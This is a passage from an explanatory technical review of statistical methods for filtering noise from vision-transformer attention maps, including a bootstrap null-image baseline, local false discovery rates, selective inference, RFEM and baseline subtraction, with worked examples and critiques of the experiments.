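$$\mathrm{LFDR}(z) = \frac{\pi_0 f_0(z)}{f(z)}$$

The numerator is the density of null cases at that score, and the denominator is the density of all cases. Neither requires estimating $f_1$, which would depend on knowing what signals look like.

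Efron's example comes from a study that compared 6,033 genes in men with and without prostate cancer. Seventeen genes had scores between 3.1 and 3.3. If we assume that 93 per cent of all the genes are null, we would expect about 2.68 null genes in that range by chance. The estimated LFDR is 2.68/17, or 0.16, so about one in six of those 17 genes is probably a false alarm. The p-value for a score of 3.2 is about 0.0007, which makes the evidence look much stronger. The two measures differ because, among thousands of null genes, a few are likely to get scores this high by chance.

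Counting cases in narrow bins gives jumpy estimates, so Efron fitted a smooth curve through the counts in 49 bins. This raised the estimated LFDR at a score of 3.2 to 0.24, just above his cut-off of 0.20 for reporting genes. He admits the cut-off is subjective, but he uses it because reporting genes with higher values risks wasting investigators' time.

For attention maps, we estimate $f_0$ from the null images and $f$ from the photograph. Suppose a null image with 784 patches has 20 scores between 1.0 and 1.2, the photograph has 50, and $\pi_0$ is 0.75. The LFDR in that range is 0.75 × 20/50 = 0.30. If there are $B$ null images, we first divide their total count by $B$.

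Eight patches are too few for a smooth curve, but a rough count is enough to show a problem. All eight null scores lie between 0.095 and 0.155, but only one real weight, the third patch's, is in that range. The formula therefore gives $8\pi_0$, which exceeds 1 if more than an eighth of the patches are null. A probability can't exceed 1, so a program would normally cap the result at 1, and the third patch would be discarded.

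The formula fails because the photograph's irrelevant patches don't behave like patches of static. The first patch takes 0.40 of the attention, which leaves the irrelevant ones with only 0.04 or 0.05, well below anything in the null image. The two-groups model assumes that null cases in the real data follow $f_0$. Efron allows individual null cases to have different distributions as long as $f_0$ is right on average, but here the average distribution of the irrelevant patches has shifted below $f_0$.

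### Estimating the share of noise

The remaining quantity, $\pi_0$, can also set the threshold. Storey and Tibshirani (2003), in *Statistical significance for genomewide studies*, dealt with the same kind of problem in genetics, where researchers test thousands of genes at once and expect a fair number of them to matter. The estimate uses only the p-values. If a case is null, its p-value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. Real signals mostly have p-values near 0. The p-values above some level $\lambda$ should therefore nearly all belong to null cases, and scaling up their number gives an estimate of how many null cases there are altogether. The formula, as *Estimating the Proportion of True Null Hypotheses for Multiple Comparisons* gives it, is

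$$\hat{\pi}_0(\lambda) = \frac{\#\{p_i > \lambda\}}{(1 - \lambda)\,n}$$

If 294 of 784 patches have p-values above 0.5, there should be about as many null patches below 0.5. That makes about 588 null patches, or 75 per cent of the total.

A low $\lambda$ makes the estimate too high because it counts some real signals as null, while a value near 1 avoids that but makes the estimate more variable because it relies on very few p-values. Storey also proposed a way to choose $\lambda$ automatically, which uses the bootstrap in roughly its original role.

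A simple way to turn $\pi_0$ into a threshold is to remove that share of the patches, starting with the largest p-values. In the example with 784 patches, this removes the 588 least significant and leaves 196. Chung and Laletin describe this option as needing no manual tuning. It adapts to the picture, because a boat that fills the frame should give a lower $\pi_0$ than a boat on the horizon, and so leave more patches in the map.

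The estimate has to include the patches that step 6 removes. A null patch with above-average attention generally has a p-value below about 0.5. If the formula used only patches with above-average attention and $\lambda$ were 0.5, almost no p-values would exceed $\lambda$, and the estimated share of noise in the image would be close to zero.

In the eight-patch example, the estimate of $\pi_0$ is inconclusive because it changes with $\lambda$. With $\lambda$ at 0 it is 6/8, or 0.75, which would leave the first two patches. With $\lambda$ at 0.2 it is 0.94, and with $\lambda$ at 0.5 it is 1.25, which is impossible for a proportion. This is partly because there are only eight tests. In simulations reported in *Control procedures and estimators of the false discovery rate*, estimates of $\pi_0$ varied widely when there were few tests and were often biased. The bias essentially disappeared only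 with strong effects and more than 32 tests.

More patches wouldn't remove the other cause. Five of the eight p-values are exactly 1, but null p-values should be spread evenly between 0 and 1. Whenever a few patches take much of the attention, the rest fall below the null scores and their p-values pile up near 1, which inflates $\pi_0$. The same displacement spoiled the LFDR. A histogram of the p-values would show whether this has happened. The qvalue package for R draws one, together with the estimate of $\pi_0$ and the LFDR, according to its manual, R-universe's *Package 'qvalue'*.

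The method ranks patches in the same order as raw attention. A patch with a higher attention weight never has a higher p-value, and Chung and Laletin note that the LFDR follows the same order. Every threshold therefore keeps the patches with the highest raw attention, including any artifact tokens among them, and changing the threshold only changes how many patches it keeps.

### A different null, a different answer

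The calculation also depends on $f_0$ being the right comparison. Efron shows how much this choice can matter with two further genetic studies, one comparing breast cancer patients with different mutations and the other comparing men with and without HIV. For each, he counted discoveries twice, first with the null distribution that standard theory predicts and then with an "empirical null", a normal curve fitted to the central peak of the observed scores.

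| Study | Discoveries with the theoretical null | Discoveries with the empirical null |
|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 107 | 0 |
| HIV | 22 | 180 |

In the breast cancer data, the scores of ordinary genes were more spread out than theory predicted, so many of them looked like discoveries. Shuffling the data didn't reveal the problem, because the shuffled scores followed the theoretical curve almost exactly. Efron attributes the extra spread to things that shuffling destroys or can't detect, such as correlations between samples and unrecorded differences between patients. Resampling pixels has a similar weakness, because it destroys the relationships between neighbouring pixels that exist in a real photograph, even in patches that have nothing to do with the answer.

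An empirical null for the eight-patch example would come from the photograph's own uninteresting patches. The five lowest weights have a mean of 0.054 and a standard deviation of 0.015. Against these, the third patch has a $z$ of about 5 instead of 0.33 and would pass almost any threshold, but choosing the five lowest by hand inflates this score. Efron's method avoids this problem by fitting the curve to the peak of the whole histogram, which would be feasible with 784 patches. However, it needs most of the scores near that peak to be null, and Efron assumes that at least 90 per cent of all cases are. A boat that fills half the frame would violate that assumption.

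## How well does the bootstrap baseline work, and what do its p-values mean?

The bootstrap baseline removes most of the attention to a square of static placed in a photograph. But a small p-value means only that a patch received more attention than patches of static usually do. It doesn't show that the patch affected the model's decision.

### A square of static

Nobody knows which patches of an ordinary photograph are noise to the model, so Chung and Laletin added their own noise. They took photographs from Imagenette, a small subset of ImageNet, and replaced a randomly placed 100-by-100-pixel square in each with static. A good filter should remove the attention on this square.

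The model was a DINO vision transformer with patches of 8 by 8 pixels, fine-tuned on parts of ImageNet. Each photograph had one null image. The researchers used the parametric method to generate both the null image and the square, so the baseline matched the noise about as closely as it could. Success on the square doesn't show how the filter handles sky, foliage and water, which don't look like this static. DINO was also an easy test case. Brocki and colleagues, who included Chung, had earlier described the attention maps of models trained without labels as having very little noise.

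Chung and Laletin measured the attention on the square by percentile. A patch at the 20th percentile has more attention than 20 per cent of the map. In the paper's main example, a picture of a dog, the patches in the square had a mean percentile of 16.24. Filtering by p-value or by LFDR lowered this to 1.90. The automatic threshold, which is based on the estimated share of noise, $\pi_0$, lowered it to 0.54.

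The square was already one of the darker parts of that map, so deleting every patch with below-average attention would probably have removed most of it without needing a null image. Chung and Laletin also used the square to set their thresholds, choosing the tenth percentile of the p-values and LFDR values inside it, which was 0.42 for both. This guaranteed that about 90 per cent of the square's patches would disappear, and it can't be done with an ordinary photograph, which has no such square. Both thresholds keep the same patches because p-values and LFDR rank patches in the same order.

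The main test avoids this problem by using a threshold of 0.3 for every image. Its measure is the average suppression factor,

$$D = \frac{\sum_k \tilde{q}_k}{\sum_k q_k}$$

where $q_k$ is the square's mean percentile in image $k$ before filtering and $\tilde{q}_k$ is the mean afterwards. $D$ is 0 if the filter removes the square's attention completely and 1 if it changes nothing. If one square falls from 20 to 0 and another from 40 to 3, $D$ is 3/60, or 0.05.

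Over 1,286 images, $D$ was 0.057 with p-values, 0.069 with the LFDR and 0.081 with the $\pi_0$ threshold, each with a margin of error of 0.003. Null images made by resampling the photograph's own pixels gave the same values within that margin. A $D$ of 0.057 means that little of the square was left in most maps, but because $D$ is a ratio of percentiles, it doesn't mean that 5.7 per cent of the attention weight on the square remained.

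These results compare the filtered map only with the unfiltered one. Comparing it with a map thresholded at its own average would have been a harder test, because the filter's first step does nearly the same thing.

### How the images were chosen

The 1,286 images weren't a random sample. Chung and Laletin kept only those in which the square's average attention was within one standard deviation of the null mean (a mean $z$ between −1 and 1). They explain that they wanted to study squares that behaved like noise, and that a square's scores can depart from the null distribution when the rest of the photograph differs a lot from a uniform null image.

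This rule excludes both the squares that are hardest to remove, with a mean $z$ above 1, and the easiest, with a mean below −1, so it doesn't necessarily make the average look better. But the method's central assumption is that noise in a photograph draws about as much attention as noise on its own, and the rule leaves out the images in which this is clearly wrong.

In the appendix, Chung and Laletin repeat the test without the selection. In several of the additional images, the square received high attention, and they say the model interpreted the static as a real signal. They still describe the overall results as quantitatively similar and the filter's average performance as "quite good". They plot these results by category but don't give a single figure for all the images.

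That is reassuring about the average but less so about individual maps. Suppose that 19 squares fall from the 20th percentile to 0 and one stays at the 80th. $D$ is then 80/460, or 0.17, which still looks like strong suppression. But the twentieth map still shows a bright square of static, even though it has passed a statistical filter.

A map that highlights the square of random pixels may be correct. Static in the middle of a lawn stands out and may well affect the model's output, for instance by lowering its confidence, in which case a faithful map should show it. The test treats all attention on the square as noise because the researchers know the pixels are random, but they don't know that the model ignored them.

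### Scattered static, another model and lung scans

Chung and Laletin also tested the same number of noise pixels, 10,000, split into many small clusters across the picture. Only 528 images passed the selection this time, and the suppression was a few times weaker at all three thresholds. They explain that some clusters fell on the objects the model was attending to. Patches there typically have high attention scores and therefore small p-values.

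The test itself may explain some of this. A patch on the dog that is half static still shows part of the dog, and by the last layer its token also contains information from neighbouring patches, so attention to it may be justified. In the first test, only patches along the edges of the square were mixed in this way. The scattered version is still arguably closer to practice, since irrelevant details in a real photograph often lie on or beside the object.

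They also tried DINOv2 with patches of 14 by 14 pixels, without selecting images by $z$. DINOv2 gave the square little attention even before filtering, and the filter reduced it further. This suggests that the method isn't specific to DINO, but DINOv2 is an easy test because it already gives the noise little attention.

The medical results are even weaker evidence. Chung and Laletin took 50 malignant, 50 benign and 50 normal lung scans from a collection of 1,097 CT images. They measured shrinkage (how much the mean attention score fell) and sparsity (how many patches had a weight of zero).

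Neither measure shows whether the filter removed the right patches. The threshold for each individual image was the median of its p-values or LFDR values, so the filter always removed about half of the patches in a scan. Deleting half at random would have produced about as many zeros. The study didn't compare the maps with outlines of tumours or with a radiologist's judgement.

The model was also the one from the noise tests, which the researchers had fine-tuned on ordinary photographs, so it made no diagnosis for the maps to explain. Brocki and colleagues had earlier fine-tuned a vision transformer to predict malignancy from a different collection of lung scans. A model like that would allow a much more useful test.

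### What happened to the rest of the picture

A filter that deleted the whole map would get a perfect suppression factor. To guard against this, Chung and Laletin also measured how much attention remained outside the square. They call the share of attention removed from the square "sensitivity" and the share left everywhere else "specificity":

$$\mathrm{Se} = 1 - \frac{\sum_{\text{square}} \tilde{a}_i}{\sum_{\text{square}} a_i}, \qquad \mathrm{Sp} = \frac{\sum_{\text{rest}} \tilde{a}_i}{\sum_{\text{rest}} a_i}$$

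where $a_i$ is a patch's attention score before filtering and $\tilde{a}_i$ its score afterwards.

This definition of specificity counts everything outside the square as signal, including empty sky, so a worse map can get a higher score. Suppose the hull of a boat has 0.5 of the attention, the sky and water have 0.4, and the square has 0.1. A filter that kept only the hull would have a specificity of 0.5/0.9, or 0.56. A filter that removed the square and half of the hull's attention but kept all the sky and water would score 0.65/0.9, or 0.72.

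van der Wal and colleagues use a measure that would put these two maps in the right order, at least for plausibility. They divide the attention on the outlined object by the attention on the background. The first filter leaves no background attention at all, while the second leaves a ratio of 0.25 to 0.4.

Chung and Laletin plotted sensitivity against specificity for five random images from each category, using 50 thresholds between 0 and 1. A filter that reduced every score by the same proportion would produce a diagonal line, so a curve above that line means the square loses a larger share of its attention than the rest of the image does.

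But the curves are of little use for judging the bootstrap. Filtering by p-value, by LFDR or by raw attention removes patches in the same order, so all three produce the same curve of sensitivity against specificity. That curve shows how well raw attention alone separates the square from everything else. The null image only affects which point on the curve a given threshold selects.

The automatic $\pi_0$ threshold is therefore the more interesting result, because it is set for each image without manual tuning. Chung and Laletin say it gives "a remarkable balance between sensitivity and specificity". It may be a useful default, but it still keeps attention on the sky.

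### What a small p-value means

If noise in a photograph received as much attention as static on its own, thresholds of 0.3 and 0.42 would let through 30 and 42 per cent of that noise, respectively.

In the picture of the dog, only about 10 per cent of the noise patches had p-values below 0.42. The static in the square received much less attention than the same kind of static in the null image, presumably because the dog drew attention away from it. So even for patches of random pixels, the p-values can't be read as ordinary error rates, and the thresholds are better understood as settings for how much of the map to remove.

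Chung and Laletin checked how evenly the p-values inside the squares were spread and found that they were skewed further towards 0 in images where the square had a higher percentile. A fixed threshold would therefore let through more noise in some images than in others.

Competition from other patches can also make relevant patches fail the test. Suppose that a photograph with 784 patches has 100 hull patches with logits 3 above the background. Each hull patch then has a weight of about 0.0075, nearly six times the average of 0.0013, and should pass easily. Now suppose that five of the background patches show a flag instead, with logits 9 above the background. The weight of each hull patch drops to about 0.0005, even though its own match with the [CLS] token hasn't changed. That is still 20 times the weight of a background patch, but it is well below the average on static, so the filter sets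 it to zero.

Static contains no flag, hull or other object that could take most of the attention. Comparing a photograph with static is a reasonable way to find patches that receive an unusually large share of attention, but it doesn't identify the patches that the model needs.

Both the observed scores and the null scores are attention weights, so the p-value, like the raw map, leaves out the value vectors and the classifier. A patch with a p-value of 0.001 may therefore add nothing to the score for "boat", or even lower it.

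Artifact tokens should also pass the filter, because their weights are high. This is an inference from how the method works, since Chung and Laletin measured attention only on static they had inserted, and mostly in DINO. *Training Vision Transformers to Focus* (2026) reports that DINOv2 produced a single patch that appeared to be an artifact, so the DINOv2 images might already contain a few cases for testing this.

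The static might also produce artifact tokens, but this would help only with a strict threshold. If 2 per cent of the null scores were as high as a real artifact's, the artifact would have a p-value of at most about 0.02, far below 0.3. Shiraishi, Miwa and colleagues (2026), who use a different statistical approach, selective inference, also warn that high attention can be an artifact of the model's computation.

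A different null image would give the p-values a different meaning. *Common Objects Out of Context (COOCo)* (2025), for example, uses real photographs as its baseline. Because a vision transformer attended to certain token positions in many images, the paper averages the attention maps over the whole dataset, subtracts that average from each map and keeps only the positive differences. If a corner patch's weight averages 0.010 across the dataset and is 0.011 in one photograph, only 0.001 remains.

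This baseline includes competition from objects and, unlike a pooled set of scores from static, keeps each position separate. It would reduce an artifact that always appeared in the same corner, but not one that moved with the background. It would also remove some deserved attention if nearly every photograph had its subject in the centre. It still wouldn't show which patches changed the model's answer.

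### Why do more null images weaken the filter?

In Chung and Laletin's tests, increasing the number of null images, $B$, weakened noise suppression, even though more null images should only make the p-values more stable. The effect was larger for the two methods based on p-values than for the LFDR.

Chance variation in a single null image is unlikely to be the explanation. If the 784 null scores were independent, a p-value of 0.3 would have a standard error of about 0.016. They aren't fully independent, so the real error may be larger, but such errors should mostly cancel out over 1,286 images.

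Adding more null images should not change a patch's p-value on average, because the new null scores fall above and below the patch's score in the same proportion as before. Chung and Laletin say that the additional scores below the patch's score push its p-value towards 0, but they don't account for the additional scores above it.

The printed formula suggests another explanation. In words, the paper describes a comparison with the null scores alone, but the formula is

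$$p_i = \frac{\#\{(z_j + z^*_{jb}) > z_i\}}{mB}$$

where $z_j$ is a score from the photograph, $z^*_{jb}$ a score from null image $b$, and $m$ the number of scores per image. Taken literally, it adds each real score to a null score and counts how many of the sums exceed $z_i$. There is no obvious reason to do this, and it wouldn't make the p-values fall as $B$ grows.

The plus sign may instead mean that the researchers pooled the two sets of scores. In that case,

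$$p_i = s_i + \frac{r_i}{B}$$

where $s_i$ is the share of null scores above the patch's score and $r_i$ is the share of the photograph's own scores above it. The second term shrinks as $B$ increases, which lowers every p-value except that of the brightest patch and lets more patches through a fixed threshold.

The third patch in the earlier eight-patch example shows the effect. Two of the eight null scores and two of the eight real scores were higher than its own. By the description in words, its p-value is 2/8, or 0.25. It stays at 0.25 (20/80) with ten null images that have the same scores. Pooling gives 4/8, or 0.50, with one null image and 22/80, or 0.275, with ten, so a threshold of 0.3 would remove the patch in the first case and keep it in the second.

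Pooling would also explain why the LFDR changed less, since Chung and Laletin calculate it from the shape of the null distribution. However, with one null image, pooled p-values could rise almost to 2, while the paper's check on how evenly they are spread assumes that they lie between 0 and 1. Pooling is therefore a plausible but unconfirmed explanation. The researchers have published their code, which should show what they calculated.

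If the p-values are pooled, a threshold of 0.3 with one null image is much stricter than it appears, and the good suppression results depend partly on that strictness. Running more null images, the obvious way to make the method more reliable, would then change the maps, so a user would have to choose a new threshold for each value of $B$.

Higher-contrast static also strengthened the suppression, and Chung and Laletin suggest adjusting both settings to get the desired amount of filtering. That is sensible for cleaning up a picture, but it makes the p-value a poor measure of evidence, because the same patch can become more or less significant without any change in the photograph or the model.

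### Testing whether filtered maps are more faithful

Chung and Laletin call their method "a practical regularization tool when using attention scores as explanations". They acknowledge that researchers dispute how well attention explains a model, that other kinds of bootstrap need investigating, and that different applications may require calibration. Their experiments support the narrower claim that the method can make maps sparser and suppress attention to inserted static. They do not support the introduction's claim that the method improves model performance, because they measure properties of the maps rather than the model's accuracy, and the filter changes only the map, after the model has computed it.

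They didn't run a deletion or insertion test, although Chung had run a similar one in earlier work with Brocki. Repeating that test unchanged would reveal little about the filter, because the filtered map keeps the raw map's order. Removing the most important patches first would give the same results for both maps until the only patches left were those tied at zero in the filtered map.

A better experiment would test the bootstrap filter's cutoff. For each photograph, the experimenter could blur all the patches that the filter sets to zero and record how much the score for the predicted class changes. They could then compare the filter with a simple rule that removes the same proportion of patches from every photograph, starting with those that have the least attention. For instance, the filter might remove 50 per cent of the patches from a close-up of a boat and 90 per cent from a picture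 of a boat on the horizon, while the simple rule removes 70 per cent from both.

If both methods remove the same number of patches overall but the bootstrap changes the class scores less, the null image is helping to determine how much of each map to discard. If the changes are equal, a plain cut-off would work as well. The experimenter should also blur the patches that the filter keeps, because the class score should drop sharply if the map is faithful.

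Blurring has the usual drawback that it creates pictures unlike those in the training data. A second version could leave the photograph unchanged, set the [CLS] token's weights on the discarded patches to zero in every head of the last layer, rescale the remaining weights to sum to 1, and recompute the class scores. This would test directly whether the last attention step depends on those patches, but not whether earlier layers had already used them.

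Both versions should include a model with known artifact tokens, such as DINOv2-g with a classifier attached. If an artifact in a patch of sky, for example, passes the filter but blurring that patch hardly changes the class score, its small p-value was a poor guide to which part of the image mattered.

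## What other statistical methods filter attention maps?

Researchers have also filtered attention maps by comparing each score with the rest of the same map, with an average over many images, or with the score the same patch gets under a neutral question. Selective inference instead tests whether the highlighted region as a whole differs from the rest of the image, without filtering individual scores. Selective inference and the bootstrap baseline both produce p-values, but they test different hypotheses.

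### Why a highlighted region is hard to test

Suppose a heat map highlights one region of a brain scan, and a doctor wants to know whether anything there is really unusual. If the doctor had chosen the region before seeing the scan, they could compare the average brightness inside it with the average outside it and calculate how often chance would produce such a large difference. But the model selected the region using the same pixels, perhaps because they happened to be bright, so this test can misjudge the role of chance.

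Suppose an image is pure noise, with 256 pixels each drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. For 16 pixels picked in advance, the difference between their mean and the mean of the others has a standard deviation of about 0.26. If a model highlights the 16 brightest pixels instead, the difference will typically be about 2.1, or eight standard deviations. The ordinary test then gives a p-value of practically zero, even though the image is only noise. Any tendency of a vision transformer to attend to unusually bright or dark patches biases the test in the same direction, even though the model doesn't simply pick the brightest pixels.

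In *Statistical Test for Attention Map in Vision Transformer*, Shiraishi, Miwa and colleagues correct for this bias. They make a map by attention rollout, rescale it to run from 0 to 1, and define the region $M$ as every pixel above 0.6. They treat each pixel's value as a true brightness $\mu_i$ plus normally distributed noise. Their null hypothesis is that the true brightness has the same average inside and outside the region:

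$$H_0:\quad \frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{i \in M}\mu_i \;=\; \frac{1}{|M^c|}\sum_{i \notin M}\mu_i$$

where $M^c$ is the rest of the image. The test statistic $z$ is the observed difference between the two averages, divided by its standard deviation.

### Counting only images with the same region

The naive test compares the observed $z$ with every value that noise could produce, whereas selective inference compares it only with the values for which the model would have highlighted exactly the same region.

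To find those values, Shiraishi and colleagues start from the real image and make the region gradually brighter or darker relative to the rest, keeping everything else fixed. Each value of $z$ then corresponds to one image. They run the model on images along this line and record the set $\mathcal{Z}$ of values at which the region stays the same. If the null hypothesis is true, $z$ follows a standard normal distribution before this restriction. Cutting out all the values that would have led to another region leaves a truncated normal distribution, and the selective p-value is

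$$p = P\left(|Z| > |z_{\text{obs}}| \;\middle|\; Z \in \mathcal{Z}\right)$$

Suppose the observed $z$ is 3, which gives a naive p-value of 0.003. If the model highlights this region only when $z$ is between 2.9 and 3.5, a value of 3 is unremarkable in that range, and the selective p-value is 0.68. If the model would have highlighted the same region for any $z$ between −1 and 3.5, the choice hardly depended on the difference in brightness, and the selective p-value is 0.001.

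Shiraishi and colleagues prove that selective p-values are spread evenly between 0 and 1 when the null hypothesis is true, so a threshold of 0.05 gives false alarms 5 per cent of the time. The proof requires the exact set $\mathcal{Z}$, which nobody can calculate directly for a vision transformer. They therefore search a grid of $z$ values, taking smaller steps where the region might be about to change. They choose the step sizes partly by rules of thumb, which they acknowledge may not suit every transformer. For an observed $z$ of 3, their settings require at least 130 grid points, whereas the bootstrap baseline can work with one null image.

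### False alarms and missed signals

The researchers tested the method on artificial images of pure noise, using small vision transformers trained to detect a brighter area. They generated 1,000 noise images for each combination of settings and later repeated the test with 10,000. With a significance threshold of 0.05, the selective test kept the false alarm rate at 5%. The rate was higher for the naive test and for a permutation test that shuffled the pixels 1,000 times and ran the model on each shuffled image.

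The permutation test's failure is relevant to the bootstrap baseline because both methods destroy the arrangement of the pixels. When pixels are independent, every order is equally likely, so a permutation test that lets the model choose a new region after each shuffle should be almost exactly valid. The failure therefore probably comes from the images with correlated neighbouring pixels, because shuffling removes that correlation.

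A Bonferroni correction, which multiplies the naive p-value by the number of possible regions, also kept false alarms below 5 per cent. But an image of 256 pixels has $2^{256}$ possible regions, so a region would have to differ from the rest by about 19 standard deviations to pass. The selective test detected real bright areas much more often.

The method also depends on the noise being close to normally distributed. It still worked when the researchers estimated the variance from the image under test, and with three other types of noise the false alarm rate rose only slightly above the chosen level. With skewed noise from an exponentially modified normal distribution, the method no longer seemed to control the error rate. The largest model tested had only 12.7 million parameters, compared with about 86 million in ViT-Base, and the images were at most 64 by 64 pixels.

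### What the test found in brain scans

Shiraishi and colleagues also trained a classifier on 700 brain scans with tumours and 700 without. For one scan with a tumour, the naive and selective p-values were both 0.000. For a scan without a tumour, the naive p-value was still 0.000, but the selective one was 0.801. Other example scans showed the same pattern, with small naive p-values whether or not there was a tumour.

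This demonstrates selection bias well, but the hypothesis is about pixel brightness, and the test doesn't use the classifier's output. If the model recognised a tumour by its texture, and the tumour was on average as bright as the tissue around it, the test would have no difference to detect. The researchers say that image filters could extend the test to features other than brightness.

A significant region may also be irrelevant to the model. Suppose rollout highlights a bright patch of sky because of an artifact token, while the model recognises the boat by its hull. The region can still pass the test because the sky is brighter than the rest of the photograph, and a small selective p-value would confirm only that difference in brightness.

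The test's result also depends on what counts as noise. In an ordinary photograph, almost any region differs somewhat in brightness from the rest, so if noise means only the camera's random error, the null hypothesis is nearly always false. For the brain scans, the researchers estimated the variance from 100 other scans without tumours. This counts normal differences between brains as noise, which may be one reason the test worked so well there. A varied set of photographs, such as boats, fridges and clouds, has no such obvious reference group.

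### Keeping scores far above the mean

Ayyar and colleagues use a simpler filter without a null hypothesis. Their method, the Rollout Feature Explanation Method (RFEM), first multiplies the attention matrices across layers as rollout does, but separately for each head. In each of the resulting matrices, it sets a score to 1 if it is at least

$$\mu_h + K\sigma_h$$

and to 0 otherwise, where $\mu_h$ and $\sigma_h$ are the mean and standard deviation of head $h$'s scores. It then adds up the filtered maps, weighting each head by its highest score before filtering.

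The eight patches from the bootstrap example show how the threshold behaves on its own. Their weights were 0.40, 0.20, 0.13, 0.08, 0.06, 0.05, 0.04 and 0.04, with a mean of 0.125 and a standard deviation of 0.116. With $K$ at 0, the filter keeps the first three patches, just as removing below-average attention did. With $K$ at 0.5 it keeps two, and with $K$ at 1 only the first. The second patch scored higher than anything on the static in the bootstrap example, but the filter removes it when $K$ is 1 because the first patch raises the standard deviation so much. One very bright artifact token could cause the filter to remove a moderately bright hull in the same way.

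The filter also cannot indicate that an image contains nothing of interest. If the scores on a picture of static were normally distributed, about 16 per cent of them would still pass with $K = 1$.

Ayyar and colleagues keep the heads separate because averaging can hide a sharp one, which is a reasonable concern. However, multiplying head 3 of one layer by head 3 of the next assumes that the two correspond, and head numbering in a standard vision transformer is arbitrary. Swapping two heads within a layer, along with their parts of the output matrix, would leave every prediction unchanged but could change RFEM's map. Rollout avoids this by averaging the heads first.

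### Does the filter make maps more faithful?

Ayyar and colleagues also tested a class-specific version, RFEM-Class, which multiplies each attention weight by the gradient of the class score before the rollout. The fairest comparison is with SAW, an earlier method that also combines rollout with gradients but has no filter.

They used two image datasets. MexCulture contains images of Mexican buildings with gaze recordings. SALICON contains scenes with several objects, where people pointed with a mouse instead of being eye-tracked. The researchers randomly selected 1,000 SALICON images. Figures after the ± signs are standard deviations.

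| Test | Rollout | RFEM | SAW | RFEM-Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MexCulture, correlation with gaze | 0.410 ± 0.173 | 0.450 ± 0.170 | 0.458 ± 0.156 | 0.489 ± 0.167 |
| MexCulture, deletion (lower is better) | 0.345 ± 0.179 | 0.323 ± 0.169 | 0.296 ± 0.154 | 0.282 ± 0.147 |
| MexCulture, insertion (higher is better) | 0.848 ± 0.090 | 0.867 ± 0.089 | 0.861 ± 0.080 | 0.878 ± 0.083 |
| SALICON, correlation with pointing | 0.550 ± 0.093 | 0.603 ± 0.090 | 0.641 ± 0.101 | 0.676 ± 0.099 |
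| SALICON, deletion (lower is better) | 0.324 ± 0.059 | 0.323 ± 0.058 | 0.323 ± 0.058 | 0.321 ± 0.057 |
| SALICON, insertion (higher is better) | 0.517 ± 0.033 | 0.518 ± 0.035 | 0.518 ± 0.035 | 0.518 ± 0.033 |

On MexCulture, filtering raised the correlation with gaze by 0.04 without gradients and by 0.03 with them. These gains are small compared with the differences between photographs, so the filter won't reliably improve an individual map. Still, an average gain of 0.04 across 284 photographs is unlikely to be chance. The 0.022 improvement in deletion is less certain. The researchers compared the methods on the same pictures, so reporting the difference for each picture would show how consistent the improvement was.

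Gradients helped more than filtering in the deletion test. Going from rollout to SAW improved the MexCulture score by 0.049, more than twice the gain from rollout to RFEM. This agrees with the earlier evidence that missing class information is a bigger weakness of attention maps than noise.

On SALICON, filtering brought the maps closer to where people pointed, by 0.053 without gradients and 0.035 with them, while the deletion and insertion scores hardly changed. The filter made the maps more plausible on this dataset, but there was little evidence that it made them more faithful to the model.

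The researchers scored each method on 5,000 ImageNet photographs by taking the area under the curve for removing the least relevant parts first and subtracting the area for removing the most relevant parts first, so higher scores are better. RFEM scored 8.05 and RFEM-Class 8.33, ahead of rollout and SAW but behind AttnLRP, a newer relevance method, at 8.69. A random map scored 0.02, and a map that marked the centre of every picture scored 1.26. The filter therefore has a measurable benefit on ImageNet, and it adds only about a millisecond to rollout's running time.

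The best values of $K$ were between 0.5 and 1. Lower values let through too much noise, and higher ones removed useful attention. Ayyar and colleagues tested $K$ on MexCulture, so if they also chose its value from those results, the gains on that dataset may be slightly overstated.

RFEM keeps high scores on the grounds that strong, infrequent attention is more likely to mark something important than the background. Artifact tokens are an obvious exception because they are also rare and strong. The method could even emphasise them, because the head with the highest single score gets the most weight in the final map.

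### Subtracting the average map

A filter can remove a high score only if its baseline is high in the same place. *Common Objects Out of Context (COOCo)*, by Merlo, Takmaz and colleagues, uses such a baseline to study LLaVA-OneVision, a model that answers questions about pictures. For each layer of the model's image encoder, they subtract the average map over the dataset:

$$\tilde{A}^{(t)} = \max\left(A^{(t)} - \bar{A},\; 0\right)$$

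where $A^{(t)}$ is the attention for image $t$ and $\bar{A}$ the average. The patches have to line up from one image to the next, so they used only pictures of 640 by 640 pixels, which made up 86 per cent of the dataset.

This method has no null hypothesis and doesn't estimate how much a score varies, so it keeps a difference of 0.001 whether the scores at that position normally vary by 0.0001 or by 0.01. Dividing each difference by the standard deviation of the scores at that position would be an easy improvement. The result would resemble the bootstrap's $z$, with real photographs in place of static.

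The softmax causes a less obvious problem with the subtraction. Suppose a map has only three patches, a corner, some sky and a hull, with average weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. In one photograph, the corner's logit is lower than usual and its weight drops to 0.3. The softmax shares the freed weight between the other two in proportion, giving the sky 0.42 and the hull 0.28. After subtraction, the sky has 0.12 and the hull 0.08. Both look like signals specific to this photograph, with the sky the stronger, although only the corner's logit has changed.

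Merlo and colleagues used the corrected maps to study how the model names objects that don't belong in a scene, such as a large piece of ham in place of an office laptop. The model gave more attention to objects that fitted the scene poorly and to objects it went on to name correctly. The findings are plausible, but the study doesn't compare them with results from uncorrected maps, so they aren't evidence that the subtraction works.

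*Emergent Visual Grounding in Large Multimodal Models Without Grounding Supervision* (2024) averages the attention maps over the words of an answer instead of over a dataset, then subtracts that average from each word's map. If a model describes a picture of a cat and a dog, the map for "cat" loses the attention that all the words share. The noisy patterns are fairly stable from word to word, so this can remove an artifact wherever it appears in that image. If most of the answer is about the cat, it also removes attention that belongs on the cat.

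*Pay More Attention To Text In High-Resolution MLLMs* (September 2026) presents a variant that computes its baseline from the instruction that precedes the request. It rescales the map for each word of that instruction, takes the median at every position and subtracts this baseline from the original map. If nothing remains, it restores the original map. This helps when the next step needs a region to work on, but the user always gets a map, even when the baseline accounts for all of it.

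### Dividing by attention under a neutral prompt

Zhang, Khayatkhoei and colleagues (2025), in *MLLMs Know Where to Look*, compare two runs on the same image. They record how much attention the model gives each part of the image when it starts to answer a question, then repeat this with the instruction "Write a general description of the image." Dividing the first map by the second gives what they call relative attention:

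$$A_{\text{rel}}(x, q) = \frac{A(x, q)}{A(x, q')}$$

where $x$ is the image, $q$ the question and $q'$ the neutral instruction. They cite Darcet and colleagues' artifact tokens as a reason for doing this, since a token can draw attention without having anything to do with the question.

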